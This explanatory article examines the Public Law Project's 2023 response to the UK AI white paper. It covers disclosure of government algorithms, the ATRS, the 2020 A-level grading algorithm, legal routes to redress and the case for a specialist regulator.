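# Public Law Project's response to the UK's 2023 AI regulation white paper

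## Why did a public-law charity object to the white paper?

The Public Law Project (PLP) objected mainly that the UK government had built its plan for regulating artificial intelligence around companies and had paid almost no attention to its own use of AI. PLP is a British legal charity that has worked since 1990 to help disadvantaged people challenge unlawful decisions by the state. It was responding in June 2023 to a government consultation on the plan. Ministers had published the plan three months earlier in a white paper, a document that explains a proposed policy, often before anyone drafts a law.

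Public law controls how public authorities use their powers. A public authority is any body with public functions, such as a ministry, a council or a police force. People who think an authority has treated them unlawfully can ask for judicial review, in which a court examines whether the authority acted lawfully rather than whether it made a good decision. The claimant has to show, for instance, that the authority had no power to do what it did or that it followed an unfair procedure.

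PLP became interested in AI through automated decision-making (ADM), the use of software, from simple rules to machine learning, to make or support decisions about people. A benefits office might use it to flag claims that look fraudulent, an immigration department to sort applications for closer checks, and a police force to compare faces in a street with a list of wanted people. An official who sees the software's score may still make the final decision. Public Law Project (2023) had by then collected more than forty examples in its own public register, across immigration, welfare, policing, prisons and education, and thought these were only a small part of the total. Shameem Ahmad, its chief executive, complained in *Government behind the curve on AI risks* that ChatGPT had caught everyone's attention while public authorities "have been using this tech for years".

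The consultation closed on 21 June 2023. Before then, Sanchez-Graells (2023) had counted PLP among the critics in *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do*. Leslie, Summers and Agerbak (2023) presented the full response on the charity's website on 28 June. PLP answered only questions 1 to 10, 17, 18, L1 and L2, which cover transparency, redress, the proposed principles and legal duty, the role of central government, the overall balance and legal responsibility.

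### What the government proposed

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), which ministers presented to Parliament on 29 March, set out five principles for anyone who develops or uses AI:

- Safety: a system should work reliably and withstand attack.
- Transparency: people should be able to find out when an organisation uses AI and how the system reaches its results, in as much detail as the risk calls for.
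- Fairness: AI should not discriminate unfairly or undermine anyone's legal rights.
- Accountability: it should be clear who answers for a system.
- Redress: people whom an AI decision harms should, where appropriate, be able to contest it.

Ministers left existing regulators to apply the white paper's principles. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and the medicines regulator would each work out what fairness required in their own field and issue guidance. There would be no new AI regulator and, at first, no new law. Ministers expected to add a legal duty later for regulators to "have due regard" to the principles, but might drop it if monitoring suggested it was unnecessary. Under that duty, a regulator would have had to show that it had taken the principles into account, but could still have concluded that its sector needed no action. Teams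 inside central government would monitor the scheme, keep a register of AI risks, look out for new risks and support trials of new products.

The UK government had good reasons for regulating lightly. AI was changing quickly, and a statute designed for the systems of 2023 might soon have been unsuitable. Ministers wanted more evidence before they legislated, and they cited a review by Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, which warned that rushed rules could stifle innovation. Most digital firms employ fewer than 50 people and cannot easily spare anyone to study overlapping requirements. Existing regulators knew their sectors, and ministers feared that a new one would interfere with their work. Regulators had also asked the government to consider the harm of not using AI, for example when a useful tool is held back in healthcare.

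Most of the white paper concerns businesses, and so do its examples. Its illustrative AI risks include deepfake pornography, biased credit scoring and household devices that record conversations, but none involves a public authority using AI. Its worked cases follow an imaginary insurer and an imaginary recruitment firm. The white paper does mention public bodies occasionally, such as when it reminds them, under the fairness principle, of their extra duties in existing legislation, including the duty to consider equality. PLP described an "almost complete failure" to deal with the public sector, which is a strong claim but close to accurate.

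### The case for precaution

Public Law Project accepted the government's aim of regulating AI in proportion to risk, but argued that applying the same standard leads to a different conclusion when the state uses AI.

PLP's first objection was that ministers were prepared to tolerate some harm from AI. By its account, the white paper's impact assessment anticipated that some uses of AI would contravene the principles without breaking any law. Regulators might then have no power to step in, and the government would learn from what happened. PLP read this as treating the harm as, in its own words, "a necessary price to pay" for making Britain the most welcoming place for AI firms. It called the approach "hurt first, fix later" because the government would make a rule only after someone had been harmed. Public Law Project's *How not to be the face of an AI catastrophe* (2023) treats "test and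 learn" as a euphemism for this approach.

Leslie and colleagues described the white paper more harshly than its text supports. They wrote that the government was "willing to accept" that AI may cause and amplify discrimination, and quoted the white paper as evidence. But the quoted sentence begins "Without government action" and belongs to a list of risks that ministers meant to reduce. PLP had better evidence in the timetable. Ministers planned to wait before legislating, and they said their approach would create no new rights or routes to redress at that stage.

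Public Law Project then asked what the public would get in return for carrying the risk. The government's answer was private innovation, and the economic modelling behind it identified three factors that matter when regulation affects innovation: the cost of compliance, how far the rules restrict what firms can do, and public trust. Requiring a ministry to disclose its own tools adds no compliance costs for a software company and doesn't restrict what it can do. On trust, PLP cited a 2021 KPMG survey of five countries in which people had less confidence in the public sector's use of AI than in any other sector's. If trust encourages innovation, as the model assumed, firmer rules for the state might even help industry.

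PLP's argument is weak on private costs. Public authorities buy much of their software, so a rule that makes a council explain a tool or test it for bias will also affect the supplier through the contract. Some suppliers will charge more, and a few may stay away. PLP wrote only that it "remains to be seen" why regulating public use would raise private costs, which puts the burden of proof on the government without settling the matter. The burden does seem to belong there, since ministers, as PLP pointed out, had considered a broad statute on the European model but had never looked at a law for the public sector alone.

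PLP could have strengthened its case by pointing out that government departments do not face the pressure that customers can put on a careless company. Someone who distrusts a bank's lending model can try another bank, but someone who needs a disability benefit or a visa cannot take the application to another state.

Nobody knew how much harm public-sector AI would do. The government took this as a reason to gather evidence, but PLP thought it was a reason to act early. It appealed to the precautionary principle, the idea that a government may regulate a serious risk before science has established it. PLP noted that the UK had done so in 1997, when it banned beef on the bone during the epidemic of BSE, or mad cow disease. The comparison is loose, because the beef rules kept a product off the market, whereas PLP wanted public bodies to go on using ADM under legal duties to disclose it and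 assess its risks. This difference makes the proposal easier to defend against the common objection that precaution blocks benefits along with harms. The objection still partly applies, because a duty heavy enough to delay a good tool harms the people the tool would have helped.

PLP argued that the danger was real, citing three foreign systems that legal challenges had stopped. The Dutch SyRI combined government records to flag people as likely welfare cheats, Australia's Robodebt used averaged income data to demand repayment of welfare debts that many people did not owe, and Michigan's automated system accused people claiming unemployment benefit of fraud. PLP saw parallels with tools in use in Britain. Existing law was enough to stop all three foreign systems, but only after they had been used on real people.

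### A duty that would not bind the state

The proposed duty to have due regard to the AI principles would have applied to regulators, but not to the ministries and police forces that use automated decision-making. Public Law Project (PLP) gave the example of the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which lets anyone ask a public authority for information it holds. Under the new duty, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the Act, would have had to promote openness about AI more actively. But it could still have enforced only the Act as it stood, and a ministry would have owed the public no more information than before. If the ministry then used AI in a novel way that no existing rule covered, a person harmed as a result could not have held it to the transparency principle. PLP thought such gaps likely because most of the relevant law dates from before government used AI widely.

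Data protection, equality and human rights legislation already applied to public bodies in 2023, as PLP set out at length in the same submission, and so did judicial review. PLP claimed only that the white paper added nothing to public bodies' existing obligations, and on the text of the proposals it was correct.

### The A-level grades of 2020

PLP's main domestic example was the 2020 A-level grading algorithm, which had already failed publicly. A-levels are the exams that most English students take at 18, and universities choose applicants by the results. On 18 March 2020 the education secretary cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. Schools instead sent in an expected grade for each student and a ranking of the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, worried that grades from teachers alone would be inflated and inconsistent between schools, so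 it designed a statistical method to adjust them.

The method started from a school's past results, as Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains. In Ofqual's example, six of a school's 89 candidates in a subject over three years, or 6.7%, got an A*, the top grade. The exam boards adjusted this pattern if the new class had done better or worse than earlier ones in their exams at 16, then assigned the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. Without an adjustment, a class of 30 at that school would get two A*s, and the student ranked third would get an A however good they were.

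Public Law Project used the episode to argue that a small error rate can hurt many people when the state applies a tool to everyone. It wrote that the algorithm had correctly predicted over 90% of grades in 51 of 55 subjects. That misreads the source, in which Ofqual compared the method's predictions with the real results of 2019. In those 51 subjects, over 90% of predictions came within one grade of the real result, so a C predicted for a student who had earned a B counted as accurate. The figure also excludes schools with fewer than ten candidates in the subject. When those schools are included, the number of subjects above 90% falls to 41, according to the data in Ofqual's annex.

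Exact matches were much rarer. They ran from 67.9% in history down to 26.7% in Italian. The last column below follows from Ofqual's percentages.

| Subject | Candidates | Exact grade | Within one grade | Wrong by more than one grade (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 47,044 | 67.9% | 98.6% | 660 |
| Biology | 63,580 | 65.0% | 98.1% | 1,200 |
| Mathematics | 83,898 | 60.6% | 96.1% | 3,300 |
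| French | 7,589 | 49.7% | 91.7% | 630 |
| Italian | 799 | 26.7% | 75.0% | 200 |

In mathematics alone, about 33,000 students would have received a grade other than the one they earned, so PLP understated the problem. Its point about scale holds even if grades that are one grade out count as accurate, because 96% accuracy still leaves about 3,300 people in one subject at least two grades out. But the algorithm made too many errors to be a good example of a nearly perfect system that fails only because it is so widely used.

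Ofqual replied to the low figures that ordinary marking is unreliable too, and that the chance of an exam script receiving the grade a senior examiner would give it falls in a similar range. *Can algorithms ever make the grade?* (Jones and Safak, 2020), an article for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies data and AI, accepted the comparison and put average exact accuracy at about 60%. But the comparison rests on a favourable assumption. Ofqual had no teachers' rankings for 2019, so it assumed that teachers would have ranked the students exactly as the exams did, as *How reliable are component grades as predictors of qualification grades* explains. George Constantinides, a professor at Imperial College London, told the Science Media Centre that this led to overestimates of accuracy. Nobody can measure by how much, because the students of 2020 never sat the exams.

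Error rates were only part of the reason students protested. Jones and Safak describe strong students whose grades fell because they attended historically weak schools, while very small classes, which are more common in private schools, kept their teachers' grades. Ofqual found no evidence of systematic bias against poorer students or ethnic groups. Both can be true, since a method may be fair to groups on average and still hold back an unusual student in a particular class. Results came out on 13 August, and within days the government and Ofqual backed down. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), students received the higher of their teachers' grade and the calculated one.

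The case also shows why PLP kept writing about ADM as well as AI. Ofqual's method, the best-known algorithmic failure in recent British government, was a fixed series of calculations on tables of past results. The white paper defined AI by its ability to adapt and to act autonomously, so rules based on that definition would probably not have covered Ofqual's method.

### Where PLP agreed with the government

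Public Law Project did not oppose automated decision-making in principle. It expected that good systems could make decisions more accurate as well as quicker and cheaper, and it did not challenge the white paper's light-touch approach to private companies. It also welcomed the duty on regulators, though it thought the duty was too limited.

PLP also agreed with the UK government's plan to regulate particular uses of AI instead of assigning a risk level to a whole technology or sector. To adapt one of the government's examples, a system that looks for scratches on machinery in a power station needs less supervision than one that helps to diagnose patients. The EU's draft AI Act sorted systems into fixed risk categories, which worried many people at two discussions PLP held in 2022. They thought that "high risk" was hard to define and that a new kind of tool could fall outside the definition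 for years before anyone amended it. PLP shared the concern, although it admired the EU's readiness to act before harm occurred.

A duty on every public authority that uses automated decision-making (ADM) would avoid part of this difficulty, because it would depend on who makes the decision and wouldn't require a list of dangerous technologies. It would also cover many harmless tools, so someone would still have to decide how strict the requirements for each tool should be.

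## How did PLP want people to find out that an algorithm was used?

PLP put disclosure ahead of its other reforms because people cannot challenge an algorithm they do not know about. Someone whose benefit stops can appeal, but unless somebody tells them that software selected their claim, they have no reason to ask whether the software was biased or had the wrong data. When PLP responded to the consultation, researchers had discovered most public uses of AI through slow work, including Freedom of Information requests.

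The UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, already entitled people to information about solely automated decisions, meaning those with no meaningful human involvement. But Public Law Project's *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector use of AI* (2024) points out that in most public bodies an official makes the final decision with the software's help. The entitlement therefore doesn't cover the most common cases. Ministers had proposed compulsory reporting for public bodies, and most people who responded to the consultation agreed, but in June 2022 the government decided not to legislate.

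PLP wanted three changes:

- Public authorities should have a specific legal duty to disclose their use of AI and ADM.
- Authorities should have to file reports under the government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template for describing such tools, and the reports should contain more detail.
- Authorities should tell each person when automation has helped to reach a decision about them.

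The personal notice matters because, with publication alone, a claimant would have to suspect that a tool existed, find the right web page and work out what it meant for their own case. PLP quoted the scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who call this "a tremendous burden on individuals". The authority knows which tool it used and has to write to the person anyway. PLP wanted the authority to explain, in plain language, what part the tool played and whether it affects some groups more than others.

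Published records can still help people who never read them. Gavin Freeguard of Connected by Data told the Open Government Partnership that civil society groups can study the records and explain them to the public. Some members of the public the government consulted on the ATRS also preferred to have specialists examine the information for them. Without a detailed record, a notice would give those specialists little to examine.

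### What a record left out

The government published the first version of the ATRS in November 2021 and piloted it with volunteers in 2022. The pilots produced six records, according to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation. Each record has two parts. Tier 1 briefly explains to the general public what the tool does and why the organisation uses it. Tier 2 gives specialists more detail, including technical information and any impact assessments.

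Public Law Project thought the template was promising but would provide too little information, even if an organisation filled in every box. Tier 1 required an explanation of how the tool worked, but officials could write one without giving the rules or criteria the tool applied. Tier 2 required a "technical specification", which seemed to mean only a label such as "deep neural network". A person could therefore read the whole record without learning why the tool had selected them.

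PLP proposed adding the rules to Tier 1. It wanted Tier 2 to include monitoring results, such as data on whether the tool worked and whom it affected. It also invited the government to consider requiring a link to an "executable version", a copy of the tool that outsiders could run with different inputs or assumptions to see the result, without altering the system the authority uses.

In an invented example, a council gives every housing benefit claim a fraud-risk score. A claim gets 20 points for each change of address in the past two years, 25 for irregular earnings and 30 for a missing document. At 60 points or more, the council delays payment and sends the claim to an investigator. One claimant has moved twice in that time and has irregular earnings, so her claim scores 20 + 20 + 25 = 65 and the council delays her payment.

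With an executable version, she can enter one move instead of two and see that the score falls to 45 and the claim goes through. If she restores the second move and enters steady earnings instead, the score is 40, which also passes. She then knows that either change would have prevented the delay. If she moved the second time to escape a violent partner, she can make a specific complaint about the council's rules. She could not have learned any of this from a record stating that the tool "uses claim data to prioritise cases for review".

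For such a simple score, the published rules would be just as useful to her, because she could add up the points herself. An executable version is more useful when a model combines hundreds of factors in a way that nobody can write down as a short list. Even then, it shows only what the model does with the facts someone enters. It can't show how many honest claimants the council has investigated, so PLP's simpler request for monitoring results may be more important.

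PLP gave a real example from the Netherlands, where Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained enough information to rebuild a scorecard that municipalities had used to look for welfare fraud. The public can use the copy to work out their own risk scores and see which characteristics count against them.

A dishonest claimant could also use the copy, changing the answers until the score fell below 60. PLP's 2023 proposal contained no exception for fraud tools. One possible compromise comes from France, where the commission on access to government documents decided that the family benefits agency could withhold the source code of its current fraud model but had to release past versions on request. Researchers could check the old versions for bias, though these would also help cheats if the agency had changed the model little since.

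### The Canadian and French models

PLP urged the government to at least match the disclosure rules of Canada and France. Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making makes disclosure depend on risk. Officials answer about eighty questions in an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and their answers determine the system's impact level. France's 2016 Digital Republic Act has no such levels and applies whenever an algorithm contributes to an administrative decision about an individual. The table shows these rules as PLP described them in 2024.

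| | Canadian directive | French law |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | An internal government rule that individuals cannot enforce | A statute, with complaints to the documents commission and cases in the administrative courts |
| Who must comply | Most federal departments and agencies, but no provincial or city bodies | Public administrations |
| What they publish | The impact assessment, before the system goes live; source code, with exceptions; for very high-impact systems, also how the parts work, audit results and a description of the training data | The rules of the main algorithms behind individual decisions |
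| What they tell each person | Above the lowest impact level, an explanation with any refusal of a benefit or service | A written notice that an algorithm played a part, and what the person's rights are |
| What a person can get on request | No separate right | How far the algorithm contributed, which data it used and from where, and the weight of each factor in that person's case |

The French law would let the claimant in the invented example ask for the weights and learn that she had lost 40 points for her two moves and 25 for her earnings. France's Constitutional Council has also ruled that an algorithm able to rewrite its own rules cannot be the sole basis of a decision about an individual, because the administration could not explain the result.

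Neither Canada's nor France's rules have worked well in practice. By May 2024, Canadian departments had published only 21 impact assessments. French administrations are also generally agreed to fall short of their duties, which PLP's report attributes partly to a lack of penalties and partly to officials not knowing the rules. Some important French systems are also exempt. For example, universities that use Parcoursup, the national system for allocating university places, are exempt from most of the duties so that they can keep their deliberations secret.

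The French example therefore complicates PLP's argument. PLP wanted a statute because voluntary and internal rules had failed, yet France has had one since 2016 and compliance is still poor. A legal duty may be necessary, but it seems to need an enforcer able and willing to punish those who ignore it.

The same report examined the European Union, Japan and the United States. Japan relied on voluntary principles. The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems, but entries for policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public. In the United States, a 2020 presidential order required federal agencies to list their uses of AI, but a 2023 study found that nearly half had not done so.

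After this research, PLP asked for more than the French law provides. It argued that a right to request an explanation helps only people with the time and confidence to use it, and recommended that authorities send an explanation with each decision. It also wanted authorities to link to the ATRS wherever people encounter a tool, so that people could learn about the tool before the decision. PLP still called for a statutory ATRS. Lawyers and researchers at a meeting it held in autumn 2023 had preferred that kind of specific duty to a general duty of transparency, which they feared would need so many exemptions that it would be ineffective.

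### PLP's own register

While the official standard remained voluntary, PLP's register listed far more tools, with 41 at its launch in February 2023 and 55 by that October, according to Public Law Project's *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023). The register describes who uses each tool, how it works and whether it may affect some groups unequally. It also flags tools for which the authority has not assessed the risks to personal data or equality.

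For the consultation, PLP analysed the 42 tools then on the register. Only 19 (45.2%) had a published government assessment of their effect on people with characteristics that equality law protects, such as race or disability. For the other 23, outsiders could not check whether the authority had considered discrimination. PLP also rates each tool's transparency. In August 2024, the ratings were low for 38 of the 55 tools, medium for 16 and high for one, according to Stuart's *Updated PLP resource on government’s use of automatic decision making*, a post on the welfare advice site rightsnet.

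These figures don't show what share of all government tools are secret. PLP compiled the register from its own information requests and the work of journalists, academics and campaigners, and these groups tend to look where they expect trouble. The register leaves out tools that nobody suspects, and dull but well-documented ones probably attract less attention. It does show that dozens of tools were in use about which the public could learn very little.

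The total PLP publishes is also out of date. According to Leslie's *Around the world in AI regulation* (2024), the charity knew of 75 algorithms by October 2024, nine of them on the ATRS. Its web page for the register still gave a total of 55 in August 2026.

### A requirement without a statute

In its February 2024 reply to the white paper consultation, the government made the ATRS a requirement for all departments and said it would extend this to the wider public sector over time. This made the standard compulsory, as PLP had asked, but only as government policy. Such a policy has some legal weight, because English courts generally expect a public body to follow its published policy unless it has a good reason not to. An Act of Parliament would give departments much less freedom to depart from the requirement.

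PLP and more than thirty organisations and individuals therefore wrote to Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, asking her to add a legal duty to the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (DPDI Bill), a reform of data law then in the House of Lords. PLP noted that the voluntary standard had produced seven records since 2021, compared with 55 tools on PLP's own register. The comparison is a little unfair, because the register includes tools used by police forces and councils, which the new requirement does not cover. But the Home Office and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which run immigration and benefits, had not filed any records.

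Baroness Jones, a Labour peer then in opposition, jointly proposed an amendment to the DPDI Bill that would have put the ATRS into law. The amendment had not been adopted when the bill lapsed at the 2024 election.

The government had explained its refusal in a 2023 written answer, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament. It said the standard was still developing, and that putting it into law too early "might hinder" efforts to keep it relevant as technology changed. Ministers promised to reconsider once it had matured. This argument has some merit, since officials did later revise the template, and version 4 of May 2025 made it easier to describe language models and off-the-shelf products. But Parliament could have imposed the duty to publish and left the template to guidance. The government also conceded in the same answer that it had no comprehensive view of the automated tools in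 use, which makes it hard to know who has failed to report.

Labour won the election and introduced its own Data (Use and Access) Bill (DUA Bill) in October 2024. Baroness Jones, who was by then the minister, no longer argued for a statutory ATRS. She told the Lords that spending controls would support the requirement, because teams would have to commit to publishing a record before they could get money for a relevant tool.

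Public Law Project was not persuaded and again recommended a statutory duty in its 2025 evidence to the MPs examining the bill. The minister had not explained what would happen if a team took the money and never published. Cheap projects would fall below the spending threshold, and tools already in use needed no new approval. DWP, for example, was using a machine-learning model to look for likely fraud in applications for benefit advances and had published no record of it.

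Official guidance supports PLP on this point. The UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) requires teams to explain how they will meet the commitment only if reviewers have put their spending request in one of the categories for closer control. A team that answers "no" is not automatically rejected, but it must give its reasons.

PLP also cited Canada to warn about rules that only the government can enforce. By February 2025, Canadian departments had published 25 impact assessments, while an independent Canadian register listed 303 tools. Comparing the two numbers overstates how many assessments are missing, because the 303 include pilots and tools no longer in use, and departments must complete an assessment only before a system goes live. But even if only a third of the listed tools had needed an assessment, about three-quarters of those assessments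 would be missing.

Britain has since done much better than the Canadian example suggested, through political pressure and an internal mandate rather than a statute. The ATRS had 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous year, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). By April 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The latest count, in Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, is 136 records from 73 public bodies as of August 2026. DWP, which had published nothing when PLP wrote to Donelan, is now one of the two bodies with the most records.

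The completeness of the collection is harder to judge. The government aimed to publish records for departments' tools by the end of 2025 and, according to the OECD article, it succeeded. But the target covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025, and it excluded the agencies and other public bodies attached to them. Nobody appears to have published an independent audit of compliance. The total number of records is also a poor measure of risk, since one of them describes the Met Office's supercomputer for weather forecasts.

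The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) sets out what departments may leave out. A department must publish a record if a tool significantly influences decisions that affect the public, or deals with the public directly. It publishes whatever it would release if someone requested the full record under the Freedom of Information Act. It removes or blurs whatever it would withhold, for example because publishing it would endanger national security or help people cheat the tool. It publishes nothing only in the rare case where it would refuse to confirm that the tool exists.

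PLP wrongly told MPs that the government had not disclosed the exemptions. The policy setting them out had come out in December 2024. PLP's complaint about how departments apply the exemptions was better founded. DWP's own security policy lets staff with a "strong justification" seek permission not to disclose a tool, and the public cannot tell which tools have gone undisclosed this way.

Other tools fall outside the requirement altogether. The policy defines an algorithmic tool as one that uses "complex algorithms", so a simple points score like the invented one might not count. Councils may publish records but do not have to. Police forces are also exempt because they are operationally independent of ministers. Only two police records existed when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology answered a request for information about the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard.

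The ATRS also does not itself provide the personal notice that PLP wanted. A department can comply by publishing a record on the government's website, without mentioning the tool in its letter to the person concerned.

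## How could people challenge an automated decision, and who should enforce the rules?

In 2023, people who learned that software had helped to decide their case could challenge the decision under data protection, equality or human rights law, or through judicial review. Public Law Project (PLP) valued these protections, but they were not designed for AI, and it was often unclear how they applied. PLP wanted the government to strengthen them, place new duties on public authorities and set up a specialist regulator. By autumn 2026, Britain still had no dedicated AI regulator, and ministers had not introduced an AI bill.

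### The routes open to a claimant

A government department might stop a man's benefit after fraud-detection software flags his claim and an official looks at the flag and agrees with it. In its letter, the department might tell him only that it has concerns about his circumstances.

Under data protection law, he can ask for a copy of the data the department holds about him and check it for errors. If the department has broken the rules, he can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) or seek compensation in court. These rights will help him most if a wrong record caused the flag. The strongest protection, Article 22 of the UK GDPR, restricted only fully automated decisions, and an official took part in this one. PLP argued that Article 22 should also apply when an official rubber-stamps the computer's score, for instance because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine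 over one's own judgement. But the man would then have to show how little thought the official gave his case, which he can't easily find out.

Data protection law also requires an authority to assess the risks before it begins a high-risk use of personal data. PLP cited section 64 of the Data Protection Act 2018 for this duty, but that section covers the police and other law enforcement bodies. Article 35 of the UK GDPR puts a similar duty on a benefits department. Neither provision requires the authority to publish its assessment, so the man may be unable to check whether the department assessed the risks properly.

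Equality law has a similar weakness. The public sector equality duty, in the Equality Act 2010, requires authorities to consider how their policies affect people with protected characteristics, including when they use software developed by others. Contributors to a 2020 review by the Committee on Standards in Public Life called it the "single best tool available" against biased data, though they were unsure how it applied to automated decision-making (ADM). PLP complained that authorities often treat compliance as a formality and are reluctant to release their equality assessments, even in response to Freedom of Information requests. The duty also only requires authorities to consider unequal effects, so a department that has studied a tool's effects carefully may still decide to use it.

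The Human Rights Act 1998 protects private life and forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of other rights. PLP listed it among the safeguards but barely analysed it.

People enforce the equality duty through judicial review, which is expensive and which they normally have to start within three months of the decision. Someone who first has to make a Freedom of Information request to find out that a tool exists could easily miss that deadline.

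PLP's review says little about ordinary benefit appeals, which are more likely to get the man his money back. Claimants usually ask the department to look at the decision again and can then appeal to a tribunal. These internal reviews decide many more social security, immigration and tax claims than courts and tribunals do, according to the *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025), the work plan of the Law Commission, an independent body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales. But a tribunal would decide whether the man qualifies for the benefit, so he could win his appeal while the software went on flagging other people for the same bad reason.

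### Cases that end before judgment

PLP claimed that the few people who learned about a tool and took legal action tended to settle before reaching court. As a result, it said, judges had given no clear principles on how existing law applied, making this "one of the most uncertain areas of public law". PLP gave no figures and named no settled cases.

In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the legal group Foxglove challenged a Home Office tool that rated visa applicants red, amber or green, partly by nationality. The Home Office withdrew the tool before the hearing without accepting that it was unlawful. Later applicants benefited, but no court decided whether a department may use nationality in this way. Both sides often have reason to settle, because the claimant gets a result without the risk of paying the other side's costs, and the department avoids a precedent that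 could affect its other systems.

PLP's claim is still too strong because of a 2020 Court of Appeal ruling. Ed Bridges had challenged South Wales Police over cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and the court ruled for him on three main grounds. The rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where, which breached his right to private life. The force's data protection assessment was inadequate. The force had also breached the equality duty, because it had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. PLP cited the case only in a footnote about data protection assessments, and gave the reference for the 2019 High Court judgment, which the police had won.

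The Bridges ruling sets some principles that would help the man whose benefit was stopped. A department that had never checked its fraud tool for bias would struggle to defend the tool in court. But the case was about police cameras in public places, and it does not settle how much an official must know about a risk score before relying on it.

### Six questions about accountability

PLP organised its criticism around six questions from the American legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who argued in 2006 that any system of accountability should be able to answer them. The table applies the questions to the man in the example.

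| Mashaw's question | The man's position in 2023 | What PLP wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Who is accountable? | The department, though he may not know that software played a part | A notice that says so |
| To whom? | A tribunal, the ICO or the High Court, depending on the complaint | A specialist regulator as well |
| For what? | Stopping his payments; he cannot see whether the tool treats a whole group unfairly | Reasons for the decision, and published assessments of the tool |
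| Through what process? | Separate appeals, complaints and court claims | A complaints procedure for that particular system |
| By what standard? | General rules on data, equality and lawful decisions, with little guidance on software | Specific duties in an Act of Parliament |
| With what result? | He may recover his money, while the tool stays in use | Enforcement notices, public criticism and legal remedies |

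PLP thought that secrecy made even the first question hard to answer. But it accepted that public bodies remain legally responsible for their decisions whether or not they use AI, so the man at least knows who is accountable. The third question is harder. Any right he exercises alone is unlikely to uncover discrimination, because he sees only his own case, and discrimination usually becomes visible only when someone compares the results for thousands of people.

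### Who should enforce the rules

PLP's first recommendation on redress was to strengthen existing safeguards. It had held two roundtables in 2022 with more than twenty campaigners, academics and people affected by automated decision-making, and the participants considered better enforcement more urgent than new digital rights.

One possibility was a complaints procedure for each system or sector. The department would tell claimants when it had used an automated system and give them somewhere to complain, with enough staff to deal with the complaints. Staff who handled every complaint about one tool might also notice a pattern that no individual claimant could see. The weakness is that the department would be investigating itself.

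PLP also wanted legislation to give public authorities specific duties. Besides the disclosure duties, they would have to publish an assessment of each tool's risks to data protection, equality, human rights and children's rights, and measure its effects once it was in use. PLP pointed to the Canadian directive on automated decisions, which requires federal bodies to test their data for accidental bias and monitor the results.

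An independent specialist regulator would enforce these duties. It would have the power to audit public bodies' tools without waiting for a complaint, so it could compare thousands of decisions. PLP argued that existing regulators lacked the money and legal powers for this work. The white paper itself reported that some of them feared they had no statutory basis for applying its principles.

The roundtable participants agreed that a specialist regulator was needed, but they worried that a specialist forum for complaints might be hard for ordinary people to reach. PLP recorded this concern but did not resolve it. The problem seems to affect complaints much more than audits, since a regulator can inspect a fraud-detection tool even if no claimant has heard of the regulator. Parliament could create a regulator to audit automated tools and leave individual complaints with tribunals and departments,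 which people already know.

PLP's other reason for wanting an independent body was to avoid a conflict of interest. Under the white paper, a team inside government would monitor how well the whole scheme worked, including the ICO's supervision of the government's own AI. Ministers would in effect be reviewing the regulation of themselves. The white paper accepted that there might be "more value in a more independent delivery" of these central tasks, but left the question for later.

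The conflict was real, but a new regulator would not remove it entirely. Ministers would probably still set its budget and choose its leaders, as they do for many regulators. Its independence would depend on details that PLP did not discuss, such as fixed terms of office or a duty to report directly to Parliament.

PLP thought that if no new regulator was created, the ICO would be the best existing one for the job, provided it got more money and stronger powers. The ICO already oversees data protection and freedom of information across the public sector. But in 2022 it had announced that it would mostly reprimand public bodies instead of fining them. PLP also acknowledged that choosing the ICO would leave the conflict of interest in place.

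There is also some tension in PLP's position. It said it did not want to challenge the light-touch approach to private companies, yet it asked for a regulator with "oversight of the entire AI landscape". A regulator covering only public authorities would have cost less and been easier to defend.

PLP also gathered support for a joint statement, published in June 2023. Public Law Project's *Key principles for an alternative AI white paper* (2023) set out five demands:

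- Public authorities must be open about their use of AI, by law.
- Someone must be accountable at every stage, from development to use, and a human must be meaningfully involved in significant decisions.
- The government must consult the public before it introduces new ADM tools.
- A specialist regulator must enforce the rules and help people to obtain redress.
- Parliament must ban uses of AI that threaten fundamental rights.

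The demands for public consultation and for bans go further than PLP's own response to the white paper. In its press release, PLP attributed the statement to "30 civil society organisations", but only 15 of the 30 signatories are organisations, including Liberty, Big Brother Watch and the Child Poverty Action Group. The rest are individuals. Seven of them listed a campaign group or trade union beside their names, and the other eight are mostly lawyers and academics.

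After the statement came out, PLP continued to discuss whether Britain needed a specific AI regulator. Its *Developing AI regulation* (2023) reports that this was one of the questions at a further roundtable that autumn.

### The government's reply

The UK government answered the consultation in February 2024, after receiving 409 written responses. Most respondents agreed with PLP that the existing routes to redress were inadequate. They said harm from AI was hard to identify and going to court cost too much. Some proposed an AI ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints without charge. Civil society groups strongly supported this idea at the government's meetings, though they warned that an ombudsman would probably receive many small complaints.

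More than half of respondents also favoured a statutory duty on regulators to have due regard to the AI principles, and about a third wanted further targeted legislation. PLP was in a small minority on who should enforce the rules, as nearly all respondents agreed that existing regulators were best placed to apply the principles and government to oversee the scheme.

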